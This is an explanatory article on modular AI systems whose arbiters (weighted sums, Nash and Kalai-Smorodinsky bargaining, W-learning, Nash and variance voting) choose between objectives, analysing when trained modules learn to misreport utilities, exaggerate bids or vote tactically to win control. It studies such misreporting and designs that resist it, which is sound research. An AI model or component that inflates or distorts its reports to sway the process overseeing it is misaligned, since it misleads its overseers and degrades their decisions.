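# Strategic misreporting by modules when a bargaining or auction rule chooses between an AI system's objectives

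## Modules, arbiters and bargaining rules

Some AI systems with several objectives consist of modules, each pursuing one objective, and an arbiter. The arbiter is a fixed rule that converts the modules' reports into one action or one division of the system's time, energy or other resources. Some arbiters add up numbers or count votes, others hold an auction, and others compute the bargain that reasonable negotiators would reach. Because every arbiter relies on what the modules send, a module whose training rewards it for outcomes that favor its objective may gain by sending a false report. Economists have long studied the same problem among people in bargaining theory and in mechanism design (the study of decision rules for participants whose preferences are private), and the vocabulary comes from them.

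A hospital robot might have two jobs, delivering supplies to the wards and scrubbing the corridors, with twelve day hours and twelve night hours to divide between them. Deliveries progress faster by day, when the wards place most of their orders, and scrubbing progresses faster at night, when the corridors are empty. Each job makes some progress at any hour, so something has to decide which job gets which hours.

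### Why build a system out of modules

A single learner with a single reward could do both jobs. But reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for what it does, normally maximises one number, so the designer must decide before training how many deliveries a clean corridor is worth. With modules, each objective keeps its own reward, and the system makes the trade-off only when it acts. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs on an agent that had to keep several internal variables in balance, much as an animal does with its needs. The version with one learner per variable learned from less experience than the single network, needed little exploration imposed from outside, and coped better with disturbances it had not met in training.

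Another reason to use modules is that each one has fewer states to learn. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) describes a simulated rabbit on a grid of 25 squares that has to find food and avoid a wolf. The positions of the rabbit, wolf and food combine to make 15,625 states, but a module that only avoids the wolf or only finds food faces 625. The saving shrinks if the arbiter needs the full state, because its table of values then has as many rows as that of a single learner without modules, with one column per module instead of one per action.

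Modules are also easy to add and remove. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) describes a robot that feeds cats in a shelter, where a request appears when a cat gets hungry and disappears when the cat wanders off. Each request has its own copy of a module, which disappears with the request. An observer can also see which module is in control at any moment. In a grid world and two Atari games, this design did substantially better than a single policy trained with the same learning algorithm. All three are small simulated worlds, so the results are better evidence of the design's appeal than of how it would perform at scale.

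### Utility and its units

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes, and assigns each gamble the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the delivery module's utility is 1 for all twenty-four hours and 0 for none. A utility of 0.75 for the day hours then means that getting them for certain is as good for the module as a lottery with a 75% chance of all the hours and a 25% chance of none.

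Suppose we multiply every number by 100 and add 7. The day hours become 82. The lottery's prizes become 107 and 7, and their weighted average is also 82, so the two options are still tied. Nash (1950) points out in *The Bargaining Problem* that if u is a utility function for someone's preferences, then so is au + b for any positive a. The preferences leave the function's scale and zero point open, much as physics leaves open the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. So nothing in the two modules' preferences makes one unit of delivery utility equal to one unit of scrubbing utility. A designer who wants an exchange rate has to stipulate one. In a trained module, the scale is whatever the person who wrote its reward function happened to choose.

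The hospital robot serves from here on as the running example. Module 1 handles deliveries and values the day hours at 0.75 and the night hours at 0.25. Module 2 handles scrubbing and values them at 0.25 and 0.75. Both resources are divisible and values add up, so half of the day hours are worth half of 0.75 to module 1; Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, call such valuations additive linear. If module 1 gets a share x of the day hours and a share y of the night hours, and module 2 gets the rest, the utilities are

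u₁ = 0.75x + 0.25y

u₂ = 0.25(1 − x) + 0.75(1 − y)

If the modules strike no bargain, the robot stays parked and both get zero.

| Division | u₁ | u₂ | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 gets everything | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Module 1 gets the day and half the night | 0.875 | 0.375 | 1.25 | 0.328 |
| Each gets its favourite resource | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5625 |
| Each gets half of both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
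| Each gets the other's favourite | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |

### The weighted sum

The simplest arbiter picks the outcome with the highest weighted total of reported utilities, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, where the designer sets the weights. With equal weights, each resource goes to the module that reports the higher utility for it. Module 1 gets the day hours, module 2 gets the night hours, and each has a utility of 0.75.

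In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars describe a design in which each module sends the arbiter a Q-value for every available action. The Q-value is the module's estimate of the total reward it will collect from then on if the system takes that action now. The arbiter adds up the modules' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

The sum depends on the units each module uses. Suppose a different programmer wrote the delivery module and scored everything on a scale four times as large. Module 1 now puts 3 on the day hours and 1 on the night hours. Since 1 exceeds 0.75, module 1 gets the night hours as well, and module 2 gets nothing. Any factor above three has this effect, even though module 1's preferences have not changed and its report is honest. Simpkins and Isbell produced the effect in their rabbit world by multiplying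 the wolf-avoiding module's rewards by ten, after which an arbiter that summed Q-values settled at a clearly lower score. They proposed an arbiter that ignores the Q-values and uses a separate reward for the whole system to learn which module to follow in each situation. It showed no such loss, but somebody has to write the separate reward, which brings back part of the problem that modules were meant to avoid.

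### The Nash bargaining solution

Bargaining rules deal with the units differently. They measure each module's gain from a starting point, the disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂), which is the utility each module gets if no bargain comes about. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the gains,

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

among the feasible outcomes that leave neither module below its disagreement value. Multiply module 1's utilities by ten and the product goes up tenfold for every outcome, so the same outcome still comes first. Add a constant to them and it drops out of u₁ − d₁. This is the main attraction of bargaining rules for a designer: the answer does not depend on the units in which each objective happens to come.

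In the running example the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the rule maximises u₁u₂. Start from the division in which each module has its favourite resource and move a share y of the night hours to module 1. The product becomes

(0.75 + 0.25y) × 0.75(1 − y) = 0.75 × (0.75 − 0.5y − 0.25y²),

which falls as soon as y rises above zero. Moving day hours to module 2 has the same effect by symmetry, and every other division is worse for at least one module and better for neither than some division of these two kinds. So the Nash solution gives each module its favourite resource, worth 0.75 to each.

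Cole and colleagues note that the Nash solution coincides with what network engineers call proportional fairness, which means that no move away from it can bring percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. For example, if module 2 gives module 1 a tenth of the night hours, module 2 loses 10 per cent of its utility while module 1 gains 3.3 per cent.

Nash started from four conditions that a reasonable bargain between two people should meet and showed that only maximizing the product meets them all. No alternative should be better for both people. If the situation is symmetric, both should gain equally. Rescaling a utility function should not change the outcome chosen. And if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the choice should stand, a condition that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. The proof rescales the utilities so that the outcome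 with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible outcome can then have a sum above 2, because mixing a little of it with (1, 1) would give a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a symmetric square with one edge along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. The first two conditions select (1, 1) in that square, and the last condition implies that (1, 1) is also the choice in the original set.

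Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the same idea to a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The theories correspond to modules, and they share no common unit. To let some theories count for more, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each gain to a power equal to the person's confidence in that theory; multiplying the gain by a weight would have no effect, for the reason just given. They tentatively conclude that at least one version of the weighted sum does better overall, so a rule's independence from units does not settle which rule to use. In machine learning, *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) includes a procedure that trains a language model on several objectives at once and uses Nash bargaining to set each objective's weight at every step.

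### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

The condition about irrelevant alternatives has always been the most disputed. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of four conditions for two parties and showed that they too single out one solution. Let b₁ be the most that module 1 could get in any feasible outcome that keeps module 2 at or above its disagreement value, and define b₂ likewise. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the efficient outcome at which

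(u₁ − d₁)/(b₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(b₂ − d₂),

so that every module gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In the running example each module could get at most 1, so the rule asks for equal utilities, and the best equal pair is again (0.75, 0.75). The agreement is no accident. The set of feasible utilities is symmetric, and any rule that is efficient and treats symmetric parties alike must choose that point.

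The two rules give different results once the problem is no longer symmetric. Suppose an upgrade lets the robot give module 1 its full utility of 1 while module 2 still gets 0.7, and the robot can also mix that plan with the one that gives everything to module 2. At every level of module 1's utility, module 2 can now get at least as much as before. Yet the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), where the product is 0.7, and module 2 ends up with less than its old 0.75. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both modules about 0.77. Its distinctive condition, monotonicity, prevents a module from losing utility when its own possibilities expand in this way.

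Multiplying module 1's utilities by ten does not change the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the module's fraction alike. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, is therefore wrong to list the solution as sensitive to scale. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions do both depend on the shape of a utility function. Garrido-Merchán works out the division of a single good between one party whose utility equals its share and another whose utility is the square root of its share, so that the first small portion matters most to it. The Nash solution gives the first party two thirds of the good, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it about 62 per cent.

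### What disagreement means inside one machine

When two people bargain, the disagreement point is normally a fact about the world, since it is what each is left with after walking away. There may be no such fact for parts of one agent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede that their theories bargain only metaphorically, and that somebody has to choose the disagreement point. They consider the worst available utility for each party, the result of doing nothing, and the random dictator point. The random dictator point is what each module can expect under random dictatorship, the rule that draws one module by lot and carries out its favourite outcome. In the running example, the winner of the draw would take all twenty-four hours, so each module could expect 0.5. The worst-case point is (0, 0), which is also the result of leaving the robot parked.

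All of these disagreement points are symmetric here and lead to the same bargain. An asymmetric point would lead to a different bargain, because a party that stands to gain little from agreement has the stronger position. Garrido-Merchán remarks that designers of learning systems usually leave the disagreement point implicit. One exception is the training method in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026), which lets the objectives compete until they reach an approximate equilibrium and then uses the result as the disagreement point for bargaining.

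### Reports, misreports and equilibrium

A report is the information a module sends to the arbiter, which may be a utility function, a disagreement value, a vote or a bid. For the hospital robot, each report is a pair of numbers, and module 1's true report is (0.75, 0.25). The arbiter can apply its rule only to the reported numbers, but a module's gain depends on the hours it receives and its true values.

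A module misreports when it reports values other than its true ones because doing so moves the arbiter's choice in its favour. An estimation error is not a misreport. Russell and Zimdars found such an error in modules that use Q-learning, which estimates future reward as if the module itself would choose every later action. In a shared system it does not choose them all, so its Q-values can be too high, which makes the arbiter's decisions worse. Switching to Sarsa, which learns from the actions the system actually takes, removes this bias. Better estimation does not remove a misreport, because the module still benefits from reporting a false value.

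With two modules, the best report for one may depend on what the other sends, which makes reporting a game. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) uses the standard setup, in which each party declares a utility function, the rule computes a bargain from the declarations, and each party judges the result by its true utility. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a set of reports in which no module can gain by changing only its own report. The equilibrium is a prediction about what parties will report under any given rule, whereas the Nash bargaining solution is itself a rule for choosing an outcome.

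The strongest guarantee a designer can ask for is that the arbiter be strategy-proof, which means that a true report is best for each module whatever the others report. Write f for the arbiter's rule, v₁ for module 1's true values, r₁ for any other report it could make and r₂ for any report by module 2. Then strategy-proofness requires

u₁(f(v₁, r₂)) ≥ u₁(f(r₁, r₂))

for every v₁, r₁ and r₂, and the same with the modules' places exchanged. The utility on both sides is the true one. As the dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* sets out, if the rule also imposes payments (here, amounts subtracted from a module's reward), each side of the inequality counts the utility after payment. The requirement is stricter than asking that true reports form a Nash equilibrium, which would only make honesty best for module 1 as long as module 2 is honest too.

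Strategy-proofness alone is easy to achieve. An arbiter can do so by ignoring all reports and always giving the day hours to module 1 and the night hours to module 2. With the values above, this allocation is also the Nash solution, but it no longer is once the wards begin to order at night.

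## When a trained module has a reason to misreport

An arbiter that relies on its modules' reports can receive wrong numbers for both strategic and non-strategic reasons. Suppose the hospital robot's delivery module again reports numbers four times too large and wins all twenty-four hours under the weighted sum. The cause may be a programmer's choice of scale, as before. The module's learning method may overestimate how many deliveries the module will complete. Or the module may have learned by trial and error to report bigger numbers because they bring it more hours.

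A report is a misreport only if it grew because larger reports won the module more hours. Rescaling and better estimation are unlikely to fix this for long while the module is still learning what to report. For example, if the arbiter forces each module's numbers to add up to one, the module can still learn to change the ratio between them.

One way to distinguish a strategic misreport from a programmer's choice of scale or a Q-learning overestimate is to change the arbiter while keeping the module's task the same. The scale will stay the same, and so will the overestimate, because Q-learning ignores who will choose the later actions. A strategic misreport should change, because an exaggeration that benefits the module under one rule may not benefit it under another. An honest report can also change, since a different arbiter will take different later actions and the module will collect a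 different reward. The test should therefore measure the gap between the report and the true value.

### Three conditions

Training gives a module a reason to misreport when three conditions hold together:

- The report is itself learned, so that training can move it separately from the module's estimate of what an action is worth.
- The learning signal rises when the arbiter's choice suits the module.
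- The arbiter does not compute the value itself and has to rely on the module's number.

A module can learn to misreport without intending to deceive. In reinforcement learning, a module varies its output slightly at random, and training makes the variations that were followed by a high reward more likely. If a module happens to win an extra hour of the night with a slightly larger report, its later reports will tend to be slightly larger.

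The arbiter also has to be present during training. A module that learned its task alone, before joining the system, has had no chance to discover which reports win. Simpkins and Isbell hope that programmers will be able to assemble agents from modules that different people wrote separately. The modules in such an agent would be prone to reporting on mismatched scales, but they would learn to report strategically only if training continued after assembly.

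### Mismatched scales

In Simpkins and Isbell's rabbit world, the food module receives 1 for finding food and −0.1 for every step without it. The wolf module receives −1 when the wolf catches the rabbit and 0.1 for every step of safety. The tenfold increase in the wolf module's rewards disrupted the summing arbiter but gave the module no information about that arbiter. The module still predicted its rewards correctly, on a scale that somebody else had chosen.

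The alternative arbiter receives a separate reward of 1 for food, 0.5 for a safe step without food and 0 for meeting the wolf. It does not use the modules' Q-values, so errors in them do not mislead it, and it performed equally well whether the modules used Q-learning or Sarsa. Inflating a Q-value would not affect it either, because a module can influence it only through the action it proposes.

### Overestimates without strategy

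Q-decomposition, Russell and Zimdars's design in which the arbiter adds up the modules' Q-values, meets two of the conditions because the modules learn their reports and the arbiter accepts them without checking. But the learning signal does not reward winning. Training moves each Q-value towards the reward that followed the action plus the module's estimate of future reward. If a Q-value is too high and the arbiter picks that action because of it, the module may collect more reward than it otherwise would, but training then lowers the Q-value towards what the module collected.

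The reports can still be far too high if the modules use Q-learning. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example in which this error paralyses the whole system. The system can achieve module 1's goal, for a reward of r₁, or module 2's goal, for a reward of r₂, or it can wait. Achieving either goal ends the episode. A reward one step away counts for a fraction γ of a reward now.

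Each module assumes that it will choose the next action. Module 1 therefore values waiting at γr₁, because it expects to reach its own goal a step later, and module 2 values waiting at γr₂ for the same reason. The arbiter adds up the reports:

| Action | Module 1 | Module 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | γr₁ | γr₂ | γ(r₁ + r₂) |
| Achieve goal 1 | r₁ | 0 | r₁ |
| Achieve goal 2 | 0 | r₂ | r₂ |

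With both rewards equal to 1 and γ at 0.9, waiting scores 1.8 and each goal scores 1. The system waits, faces the same choice again, and so waits forever. With equal rewards, this happens at any γ above 0.5. Laroche and colleagues point out that adding randomness to the policy does not help, because the options are not tied and the wrong one, waiting, scores highest.

Both modules end up with no reward, although reaching either goal would have given one of them its full reward, so strategic misreporting is a poor explanation for the inflated values. Modules that use Sarsa learn from the actions the system actually takes. Since endless waiting earns nothing, their reported value of waiting falls towards zero, and the arbiter then chooses one of the goals.

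The trap can arise only if some action is worse for a module than losing a turn. The hospital robot's timetable is safe, provided that an hour of deliveries sets scrubbing back no more than an hour of standing still does. Steering the robot through the building is riskier, because a step towards one ward can be a step away from a dirty corridor. In a maze game with fruit to collect and two ghosts to avoid, Laroche and colleagues found that modules of this kind got stuck when γ was high. At low γ they scored well, but became very unstable when the experimenters added noise. Modules that predicted the arbiter's real choices scored well and stayed stable even with the noise.

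### An urgency score set by a formula

An arbiter can also have each module report how urgent its proposal is. Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, describes a robot whose modules each propose an action together with a score, W. The robot carries out the proposal with the highest score. Each module pursues only its own reward (the subtitle calls them "selfish Q-learners"), so the modules seem likely to exaggerate their scores.

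The score, however, comes from a fixed formula. After each step, every module whose proposal lost updates its score for that situation:

W ← (1 − α)W + α(P − A)

Here P is the reward the module predicted if the robot followed its proposal, A is what it got instead (the immediate reward plus its estimate of future reward), and α is a learning rate that shrinks with experience. So W settles at the module's average loss when the robot follows the current winner's proposal.

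Suppose the delivery module predicts 10 if the robot drives to the ward and 4 if it scrubs, a loss of 6 if scrubbing is chosen. The scrubbing module predicts 8 if the robot scrubs and 7 if it drives to the ward, a loss of 1 if delivery is chosen. If the scrubbing module starts with the higher score, the delivery module's score climbs towards 6 and overtakes it. The scrubbing module's score then moves towards 1 and never catches up, so the robot delivers. The rule selects the module that would lose more, and neither module needs any information about the other.

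Here too the modules learn, but they learn Q-values, which training corrects for accuracy, and the formula sets their scores. A module's score rises when it loses and does worse as a result, and stays fixed once it wins. Humphrys explains that a winner has no loss, so if the formula kept updating its score, the score would fall towards zero until another module overtook it, and control would pass back and forth indefinitely.

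Larger rewards produce larger scores, as Humphrys intended. A designer can build a strong predator-avoider with a penalty of −10 or a weak one with a penalty of −0.1, and the strong one will control the robot in more situations. To find good combinations of reward functions, Humphrys used a genetic algorithm, a search that breeds new candidates from the most successful old ones. It kept the combinations whose robots performed best overall, so a module with inflated rewards could survive only in a robot that did well with it.

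A small change would create an incentive to exaggerate. If reinforcement learning set W to increase the module's own reward, any module with even a slight preference would gain from a higher score and face no penalty for it. Scores would then rise to the maximum the designer allowed.

### Learned votes

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built a system that meets all three conditions. Their agent is unsure which ethical theory is right, the problem that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt approached through bargaining. Each theory is a module with its own reward function. Utilitarianism counts everyone who is harmed, while deontology, in this simplified form, counts only harm that the agent causes. Each theory also has a credence, the designer's degree of belief in it, and the credences add up to one.

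Their first arbiter uses a method they call Nash voting, named after the Nash equilibrium and unrelated to the Nash bargaining solution. At every step, each theory votes on each available action with any number, positive or negative. The arbiter weights each vote by the theory's credence, adds up the weighted votes for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. Each theory has a budget for the whole episode, and the absolute value of every vote is subtracted from it. If a theory's votes exceed what is left, the arbiter scales them down to fit.

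All theories have the same budget, and the arbiter takes credence into account only when it counts the votes. Ecoffet and Lehman explain that they did not make budgets proportional to credence because a module could then gain influence just by counting as two. Suppose a vote of size v uses v² of a budget, and deontology has a budget of 0.4 and utilitarianism 0.6. Deontology can cast a vote of √0.4, about 0.63, and loses to utilitarianism's √0.6, about 0.77. If deontology is instead divided into two variants that agree about the case at hand, each with a budget of 0.2, together they can cast 2√0.2, about 0.89, and win.

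Each theory's votes come from a separate neural network, trained by reinforcement learning to maximise that theory's total reward. The training environments were small grid versions of the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless somebody intervenes.

In the simplest version, the trolley is heading for X people, and the agent can divert it onto a track where it will hit one. Utilitarianism scores diverting at −1 and doing nothing at −X, while deontology scores them at −1 and 0. The theory with the higher credence determined the choice whatever the value of X, even though one would expect the utilitarian vote to carry more weight with ten people on the track than with two. Because there was no later decision to save for, each theory did best by spending its whole budget on its favourite action, however small its preference.

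When an episode contained two such dilemmas in a row, with one budget for both and the second X still unknown, each theory's module began to save part of the budget for the second dilemma if little was at stake in the first. The outcome of the first vote then depended somewhat on the number of people at risk. A budget discourages exaggeration only when the module has something else to spend it on.

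### The missing compromise

The double trolley problem adds a third option. The agent can push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley, divert the trolley so that it now hits two people, or do nothing.

| | Push the man | Divert (hits 2) | Do nothing (hits X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Altered deontology | −1 | −4 | 0 |

Diverting is not the top option under either theory, but it scores only one point below the top option under each. With ten people on the track and each theory's worst outcome as the disagreement point, the gains from diverting are 8 and 3, and their product is 24. The product for each of the other options is zero, because each is one theory's worst outcome. An arbiter that had the true values and used the Nash bargaining solution would divert the trolley.

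Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting always pushed or did nothing, depending on which theory had the higher credence. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the whole dilemma comes down to one vote, utilitarianism has a credence of 0.55, and each theory has a budget of 1. If utilitarianism spends its whole budget on pushing, pushing gets 0.55 points. Deontology has 0.45 points, and each point it spends against pushing or for another action narrows pushing's lead over that action by at most one point, so pushing wins by at least 0.1. An honest utilitarian vote, showing only a slight preference for pushing over diverting, could only put that win at risk.

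On the grid the agent needs several steps to reach an outcome, so a theory must also decide when to spend. Ecoffet and Lehman suspected that the networks were exploiting what they had learned about their opponents. To check, they trained a variant in which each network was randomly assigned to play utilitarianism, deontology or "altered deontology", with an input that identified its own role but not its opponent's. They included altered deontology, which is not a serious ethical position, only to make the opponent hard to predict. When utilitarianism met deontology in the test, the agent sometimes diverted the trolley.

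This experiment comes closest to the comparison suggested above. Only the information available in training changed, while the theories' true values and the voting rule stayed the same. Honest reports of those values should therefore have stayed the same too. But the training run was unstable, so the result is suggestive at best.

Ecoffet and Lehman mention another tactic that they did not investigate. A theory might steer the agent into situations where the stakes are high for its rival, so that the rival uses up its budget. The theory would gain through the actions it wins, without having to cast a misleading vote.

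### Reading the values instead

Their second arbiter does not ask for votes. Each theory has a network that learns Q-values by a method close to Sarsa, and the arbiter turns the Q-values into votes itself:

vote of theory i for action a = (Qᵢ(a) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ is the theory's average Q-value over the actions available in the current situation. To find σᵢ, the arbiter takes the variance of the Q-values across actions, averages it over the situations the system meets, and takes the square root. Under this method, called variance voting, the arbiter still multiplies the votes by credence and picks the action with the highest total. Multiplying all of a theory's rewards by ten has no effect, because σᵢ grows tenfold too.

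Variance voting takes the stakes into account because it averages the spread over situations. If the arbiter divided by the spread in the current situation alone, a choice between two options would always produce votes of +1 and −1, whether two lives depended on it or ten. In the simple trolley problem, treated as a single choice with X spread evenly between 1 and 10 as it was in training, utilitarianism needs a credence above about 37 per cent to prevail when X is 10, and about 84 per cent when X is 2. Variance voting also responded to the stakes in the experiments, even when there was only one decision to make.

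The trained agent also found the compromise in the double trolley problem. It diverted the trolley when the two credences were fairly close, and more readily as the number of people at risk rose. This matches the arbiter's behaviour under the same simplification. When X is 10, the arbiter diverts the trolley if the credence in utilitarianism is between about 14 and 80 per cent. When X is 3, the range is about 57 to 80 per cent.

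Variance voting can also arise from tactical voting. Suppose theories still choose their votes under a budget with quadratic costs, but may only submit shifted and rescaled versions of their true Q-values. Shifting all the votes in a situation does not affect the result, so each theory subtracts their average to minimize the cost. It then scales the votes up until the budget runs out. If the sequence of situations is fixed, the result is exactly the formula for variance voting. Every theory exaggerates as much as it can under the same standard, but none can misstate how its options compare with one another.

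The arbiter still needs accurate values. In another version of the problem, a guard protects the large man, and the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push. When the theories learned by ordinary Q-learning, utilitarianism voted heavily for the lie because its Q-values were calculated as if the push would follow, but it then lost the vote on pushing. The agent lied but did not push, which served neither theory. This did not happen when the Q-values reflected the agent's real behaviour.

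A more serious weakness appears when the agent gets an extra option that both theories rank last. In the "doomsday" version, it can trigger a disaster that scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never does so, but having the option changed many of its decisions from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The −300 increases the spread of the utilitarian Q-values much more than the −10 increases deontology's, and dividing by that larger spread shrinks the utilitarian preference between the ordinary options. In the single-choice calculation with X at 10, the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley rises from about 37 per cent to about 78 per cent.

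Deleting options that every theory rejects would solve this case, but adding a third theory that favors disaster, even with a tiny credence, would bring the option back. Nash voting was immune because the theories did not need to cast votes against an action that neither would support. Ecoffet and Lehman connect the trade-off with Arrow's theorem, an impossibility result about voting rules. They also construct a decision problem in which variance voting never settles, because taking either branch changes the spreads enough to make the other branch win.

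### How much weight the experiments can bear

These are early results from small grid-world simulations, with one training run per variant. Some of the Nash voting runs did not reach a stable outcome, and for those Ecoffet and Lehman published the chart they judged closest to the equilibrium. When they combined the double trolley problem with repeated decisions, they could not tell whether a stable outcome existed. With quadratic costs, Nash voting sometimes chose the compromise, but they attributed this to unstable training.

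The findings about indifference to stakes and the missing compromise are better supported than the rest, because they result from the voting rule itself. Larger experiments are needed to determine how often trained modules find subtler tactics over long sequences of decisions. Other work on moral uncertainty in machines addresses different questions. *Accounting for Context* (2026), for example, examines how context affects the credences used in the arbiter's calculation.

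### Asking a module or computing its preferences

There is a broader argument that internal conflict will be strategic in any capable agent. Often the biggest obstacle to one goal is another goal in the same system, so a goal that can learn from experience will develop ways to avoid or win such conflicts, as seems to happen in human minds. On this account, the weighted sum makes sense only for an outside observer who already knows every part's utilities. The parts themselves would have to rely on one another's reports, and any of them could misreport. An arbiter that picks the plan with the highest reported value would give each part a reason to overstate the value of its own plan. The parts would do better to agree on a procedure that each does best by following, such as the rule that one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece.

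Ecoffet and Lehman argue that although people are hard to get to reveal their true preferences, a designer can in principle compute a module's preferences. Variance voting computes preferences this way, and its theories had no opportunity to vote tactically.

The argument about learning goals does not apply to every goal that can learn. Modules in Q-decomposition and W-learning learn a great deal from experience, but they are trained to predict well, so they do not get better at competing for control. The argument applies when learning can change what a module reports and winning improves the module's learning signal. Both conditions hold in a bidding system such as Shabadi and Mallik's, where modules learn their bids by competing for control.

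The reply works only if the module contains a value that training has kept accurate. If training adjusted the whole system at once, the reward from the arbiter's choices would also change the networks that produce the Q-values, and those networks could learn to inflate their numbers just as the voting networks did. The Q-values would then be strategic reports, but the designer might not notice because the arbiter would still seem to be reading values. Where goals have formed inside one large network, there may be no separate Q-value to read, and the designer would have to look for one in the network's internals.

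## Exaggerated utilities under different arbitration rules

The misreport a module learns depends on the arbitration rule. Some rules reward a module for reporting larger utilities, and others reward it for changing the proportions between them. For now, we assume the disagreement point is fixed at (0, 0), so modules can misreport only their utilities.

### Larger numbers under a weighted sum

Under the weighted sum, a module can win just by reporting larger utilities. Module 1, for example, won all twenty-four hours by multiplying its values by four. If module 2 is also learning, it can multiply its own values in response, so neither module can choose a factor large enough to guarantee that it keeps winning.

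Suppose the arbiter accepts no number above some maximum and splits ties evenly. Reporting the maximum for both resources is then at least as good for each module as any other report, whatever the other module sends. When both modules do this, their reports are identical and each gets half of both resources, worth 0.5. Honest reports would have given each 0.75, so exaggeration reduces the total by a third.

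A designer might instead require each module's reported values to add up to one. This works with two resources, because modules with equal totals cannot outbid each other on both, but it fails with three. Suppose the robot also has weekend hours, and the true values for day, night and weekend are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for module 1 and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for module 2. Honest reports give module 1 only the day hours. It wins them easily and narrowly loses the night hours, so it can gain by moving points from day to night. If it reports 0.25, 0.45 and 0.3, it wins both, which raises its true utility from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowers module 2's from 0.8 to 0.4.

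### One resource under the Nash solution

The Nash solution ignores scale, so a misreport has to change the shape of the utility function. The simplest case has one divisible resource. Suppose the two jobs share a single battery charge, module 1 gets a share x, and the utilities are

u₁ = xᵃ and u₂ = (1 − x)ᵇ,

with both exponents above 0 and no higher than 1. An exponent of 1 means that every unit of charge is worth the same. A lower exponent means diminishing returns: with a = 0.5, a quarter of the charge already gives module 1 half of its full utility. The product xᵃ(1 − x)ᵇ is largest where a/x = b/(1 − x), which gives

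x = a/(a + b).

If a is 0.5 and b is 1, module 1 gets a third of the charge when both modules report honestly. If it reports a = 1 instead, it gets half, which raises its true utility from 0.58 to 0.71 and lowers module 2's from 0.67 to 0.5. Module 1 gains a little less from the same misreport under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, where its share rises from 38 per cent to half.

*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) uses the same numbers in an example where the European Union and a candidate country negotiate tariffs. Each side does better by reporting a linear utility function than a square-root one, whatever the other side reports.

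Crawford and Varian's *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (1979) established the general result for two parties who divide one good. It assumes that the arbiter accepts only concave reports, meaning those with constant or diminishing returns. Each party's best report is then a straight line, whatever the other reports, and the outcome is an even split. Yakar Kannai had obtained the corresponding result for several goods in 1977, also assuming that everybody knows how each party ranks the possible bundles. A party can then misreport only how strongly it prefers one bundle to another, and its best report is the least concave function that fits the known ranking. Kıbrıs explains that this is because a bargainer does better against an opponent with a more concave utility function, under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

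With one resource, then, the arbiter gets no information about diminishing returns. It divides the charge evenly whether or not one job could do almost as well with a quarter of it.

An arbiter that rescales every utility function to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them up rewards the opposite misreport. Suppose module 2 honestly reports 1 − x, and module 1 reports that its utility rises linearly to 1 at 95 per cent of the charge and stays there. Up to that point, each unit of charge adds slightly more to module 1's reported utility than it takes from module 2's, so the arbiter gives module 1 the full 95 per cent. The same report would get module 1 only half under the Nash solution. If both modules misreport this way, they can reach an equilibrium in which each reports complete satisfaction at half the charge and the split is even again.

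### Reports with increasing returns

Without the restriction to concave reports, module 1 could report a = 9 against b = 1. An arbiter that maximised the product only over possible shares would give it nine tenths of the charge, and modules would keep raising their reported exponents, just as they raise their factors under the weighted sum. An arbiter that can also use lotteries would instead toss a coin for the whole battery, because the report implies that half the charge is worth almost nothing to module 1. The coin toss gives module 1 a true expected utility of 0.5, less than the 0.58 it would have got by reporting honestly.

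*Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) analyses a game of this kind for two parties whose rankings of bundles are known. The coin decides whenever sharing is worse than gambling according to the reports. No report is best against every rival report any longer, and there are many equilibria. An efficient division can be an equilibrium outcome if and only if both parties truly like it at least as much as the coin toss. Gómez's worked example reduces to the battery example with a = 0.5 and b = 1. In that case, module 1's equilibrium share can be anything from a quarter to a half, which includes the third it gets under honest reporting.

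A party that can commit to a report first can choose the division it likes best in that range, because the other can then do no better than accept. Among modules in training, this advantage would probably go to the one whose reports settled first. There are also equilibria in which both parties ask for too much and the coin toss decides the outcome. In the battery example, each module then gets 0.5 on average, while the honest division would give them 0.58 and 0.67.

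### Two resources

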